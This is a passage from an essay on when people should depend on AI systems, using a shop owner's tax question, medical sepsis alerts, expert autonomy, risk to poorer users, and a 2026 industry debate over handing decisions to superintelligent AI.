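- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

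Preemptionists can accept the first three, because these are reasons to doubt that the system is an authority on the question, so the disagreement is only over the last.

The shop owner would struggle to apply most of this list. She doesn't know which subjects, if any, her assistant has been validated on, and she would learn of recurring errors only if someone else found and reported them. She can ask a second assistant, though it may share the first one's mistakes. But she knows things the assistant doesn't, such as that she bought the van from her brother and that he still borrows it on Sundays. Since she has excellent reasons for her beliefs about the van but poor ones for her beliefs about the law, she should trust the assistant over her own guess about the rule, but tell it the facts and ask again, which is one of the responses Lange recommends.

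Another reason to keep some of one's own judgement is that some authorities are bad. Jennifer Lackey has objected that preemptionism could trap people in corrupt communities, because followers who have set their own reasons aside have no basis for questioning a leader. Even a novice's common sense can expose some bad advice. If the assistant told the shop owner that she could deduct the cost of her daughter's wedding, she should doubt that answer and probably its other answers too.

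Lange also hopes his approach will keep experts in practice, because they have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. This seems optimistic, since the plant operators Bainbridge described were also supposed to stay alert, and she expected their skills to fade anyway. Lange concedes that few current AI systems meet his standard, and thinks carefully tested programs for reading medical images come closest.

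### When dependence becomes harmful

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, describe how dependence on a program can leave a clinician with no acceptable choice. At that moment, she can't assess its output or justify the moral risk of ignoring it, so she has a moral obligation to do what it recommends.

Suppose a hospital program warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor on duty sees nothing wrong, but she can't check how the program reached its result, and laboratory tests will take several hours. If she ignored the warning and the patient died, she would have no defence. So she gives antibiotics and takes responsibility for a decision she wasn't really free to make.

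The program doesn't have to be very accurate for this to happen. If only 20 of every 100 warnings are right, but unnecessary antibiotics do little harm and untreated sepsis often kills, she should still treat all 100 patients. Greater accuracy would give her even more reason to act on each warning. So testing a program thoroughly, which is usually the best safeguard, doesn't remove this kind of dependence.

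"Harmful" is arguably the wrong word if the patients do better. Pozzi and colleagues are concerned partly with the doctor's standing as a professional, and a hospital might reasonably sacrifice some of that to save lives. But patients also lose something if her doubts are sound and she can't act on them. Pozzi and colleagues think a better-designed working environment can address the problem. For example, a hospital could give the doctor something to base a judgement on, such as a rapid blood test or a senior colleague on call who examines the patient before seeing the warning.

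The shop owner can't assess the AI's answer either, but she can refuse to act on it. She could leave the van out of her return and pay some extra tax, and nobody would blame her. Her position would be closer to the doctor's if the tax office accepted only returns prepared by an approved assistant and fined anyone who changed its figures.

Even people who can refuse to rely on an AI system need some sign of when they should. *Caveat Usor* (2023) describes trust in an AI system as no longer questioning whether it is doing its job. It argues that this trust should always come with vigilance, a readiness to start questioning again when signs of malfunction appear. Vigilance demands much less than checking every answer, and constantly searching for faults would be incompatible with trust.

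Vigilance works only if failures produce signs that users can recognize. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out in *Autonomy by Design* that a radiologist can see when a patient in a scanner stops holding their breath, and knows that the image will be poor. Pilots learn what each warning light means. AI systems usually lack comparable signs, and they can give confident but wrong answers on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they handle well. It is unfair to tell users to watch for failures without giving them signs to look for. Whoever offers the system should either supply such signs or have someone else look for the failures.

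### What people would lose if every answer were right

If an assistant never made a mistake on any question with a known answer, the arguments about error would no longer apply, but people might still have reasons not to depend on it completely.

People who relied on AI for correct answers would understand less. Hila distinguishes between belief that comes from a reliable source and "reflective" knowledge, which involves grasping why something is true. He accepts that nobody can have reflective knowledge of everything, and that people can instead assess how reliable their sources are. But he thinks they have a duty to hold themselves to the standard of reflective knowledge in their own areas of competence, and he fears that correct answers on demand will remove the incentive to do so.

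The shop owner would notice the loss only occasionally. If she understood why private use reduces her deduction, she might realize before buying a second van that using it only for deliveries would save her money. Otherwise, she wouldn't know to ask. But a good assistant could point this out unprompted, so the practical value of understanding will shrink as assistants improve. She may also be content never to understand tax law.

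Dependence on AI is harder to justify for an expert, such as an accountant, than for a layperson. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that the Enlightenment ideal of judging the evidence for oneself still suits people who serve as experts, even if it doesn't suit everyone else. This is compatible with Hardwig's argument. A layperson can sensibly defer to experts because they have looked at the evidence. If the experts merely deferred to the same AI assistant she uses, she would gain nothing by consulting them.

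Buijsman and colleagues make a similar distinction about autonomy. They focus on a person's ability to govern herself within a particular field, which she can lose while remaining just as free in the rest of her life. This ability requires both competence and values that are really her own. They don't regard every loss as a problem, since a programmer who can no longer write code alone may achieve more of what she wants with an assistant. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and the values behind them.

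An AI assistant could change someone's values without giving a wrong answer. Suppose an accountant who used to advise nervous clients to pay a little more tax and avoid a dispute starts using a program that always proposes the lowest bill the law allows. Every figure is correct, but after some years she may think of the lowest bill as the purpose of her work, without ever having decided to change her mind. If she had compared the two approaches and come to prefer the program's, it would be hard to object.

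Depending on a machine doesn't relieve people of responsibility. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who outsource part of their work to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes in the result, though they may sometimes share this responsibility with the designers. Likewise, the shop owner is still responsible for the tax return she signs. But people may stop feeling responsible. One member of the public quoted in *Cautious optimism*, a study of attitudes to medical AI, feared that overreliance might weaken people's sense of responsibility for their own care and for others in their community.

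Some decisions also require reasons. If an official refuses somebody a disability benefit, the claimant is entitled to ask why and to dispute the answer. An official who could say only that the program is never wrong would give the claimant nothing to dispute. She might be treated badly even if the refusal is correct. In such cases, somebody has to be able to explain the decision in terms the claimant can challenge, however reliable the system is.

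Finally, a society in which everyone depended on the assistant would have no way of knowing whether its answers were still right. Suppose the law changes, the assistant starts making a new mistake, and each independent accountant has a 5% chance of noticing it within a year. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, with 60 accountants, but only 23% with five. A country with thousands of independent accountants could therefore lose most of them without much danger, but if it lost nearly all of them, the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

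Most people can depend on AI as long as some experts keep working without it. But an accountant who works everything out herself takes longer, while everybody benefits when she finds a mistake. Few firms will accept slower work for the common good. A society that wants independent experts will probably have to pay for them, perhaps through a tax office or a professional body that employs people to work without AI.

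### Who bears the risk

The shop owner has talked about phoning an accountant, but many people can't afford an expert. For them, the alternative to AI advice may be no advice. Suppose a correct claim for the van would save $400 in tax, a wrong claim would cost $500, and the assistant is right 90% of the time. Acting on its advice to claim is worth an average of 0.9 × $400 − 0.1 × $500 = $310. If she first paid an accountant $30 to check the advice, and the accountant caught every mistake, the average would rise to 0.9 × $400 − $30 = $330.

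In this case, the assistant is worth $310 compared with having no help, and the accountant adds only another $20. Withholding the assistant until it was as good as an accountant would be hard to justify, because it would deny people a large gain to protect them from a much smaller loss. But if a wrong claim cost $5,000, acting on the assistant's advice alone would lose her $140 on average, and she would do better to claim nothing. The accountant's check would still leave her $330 ahead. So relying on an assistant alone is sometimes worse than having no help, and lacking an expert hurts poor people most when mistakes are most serious.

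When people have no alternative to AI, that may be because someone chose not to provide one. A city might close a free legal advice centre because residents can now ask a chatbot, then defend the chatbot by saying they have no other source of advice. The fair comparison is with what the city could reasonably have provided. Wealthier residents would keep their lawyers and use AI as well, while the people least able to recover from a mistake would rely on AI alone. One remedy would be for the city to spend what it saves on human advisers for the cases where mistakes do the most damage.

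The person who decides to rely on AI often isn't the one who bears the risk. A developer collects a subscription even if the program's tax advice is wrong. An accountant who doesn't check the program's answer saves herself time, but her client bears the risk of an error. Dependence is easier to defend when the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it, or when whoever profits has to pay for the mistakes. A shop owner who knowingly risks an error in her own tax return has less reason to complain than a patient whose doctor never disclosed using AI.

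Children can't give this kind of agreement. They have always depended on adults whose competence they couldn't judge, so dependence isn't wrong in itself. But a child who never learns a basic skill loses choices she doesn't yet know about, which is why a good teacher tries to make herself unnecessary. An assistant for children should therefore meet a stricter standard than one for adults, and should leave children better able to do without it.

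The same standard applies to people who seek help because they are struggling. Buijsman and colleagues note that patients normally depend on a therapist to some degree, but that the therapist has a duty to help them recover their autonomy. They cite a study of Replika, a companion chatbot also marketed as a way to improve mental health, in which some users said they could no longer go for a walk without it. Replika may have helped them, and some lonely people have nobody else to talk to. But a service that people find harder to leave the longer they use it undermines the autonomy that a therapist should help restore.

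### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so and, in many cases, should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

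Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

One can defend handing some life-critical decisions to AI on much the same grounds that Hardwig gives for deferring to doctors. If a program drives more safely than people do, insisting on human drivers will cause more deaths. A passenger can't judge the program's driving technique, but crashes are easy to count, and a regulator can take the cars off the road if crashes become more common. The passenger's dependence is therefore much safer than the shop owner's, although more is at stake.

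Governing is different because it includes choosing what to aim for. Hardwig restricted his argument to claims for which there can be evidence. Evidence can show how much a tax on vans would reduce traffic, but it can't settle how much hardship for small shops would be acceptable in exchange for quieter streets. No track record could show that a system was right about that, so citizens would lack the usual reason for deferring to it. If they gave up such choices, they would also need a way to take them back and enough understanding to know when they should.

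Amodei's distinction is sound, but it may be hard to maintain. A program that decides one benefit claim is completing a task, while one that decides every claim in the country also sets policy by how it treats borderline cases. Similarly, the law might not say whether the shop owner's Saturday drive to her cousin counts as business use. If every shop owner, accountant and tax inspector asked the same assistant, its usual answer would become the rule, although no legislature had voted for it. A legislature could still change that rule, but only if someone noticed it.
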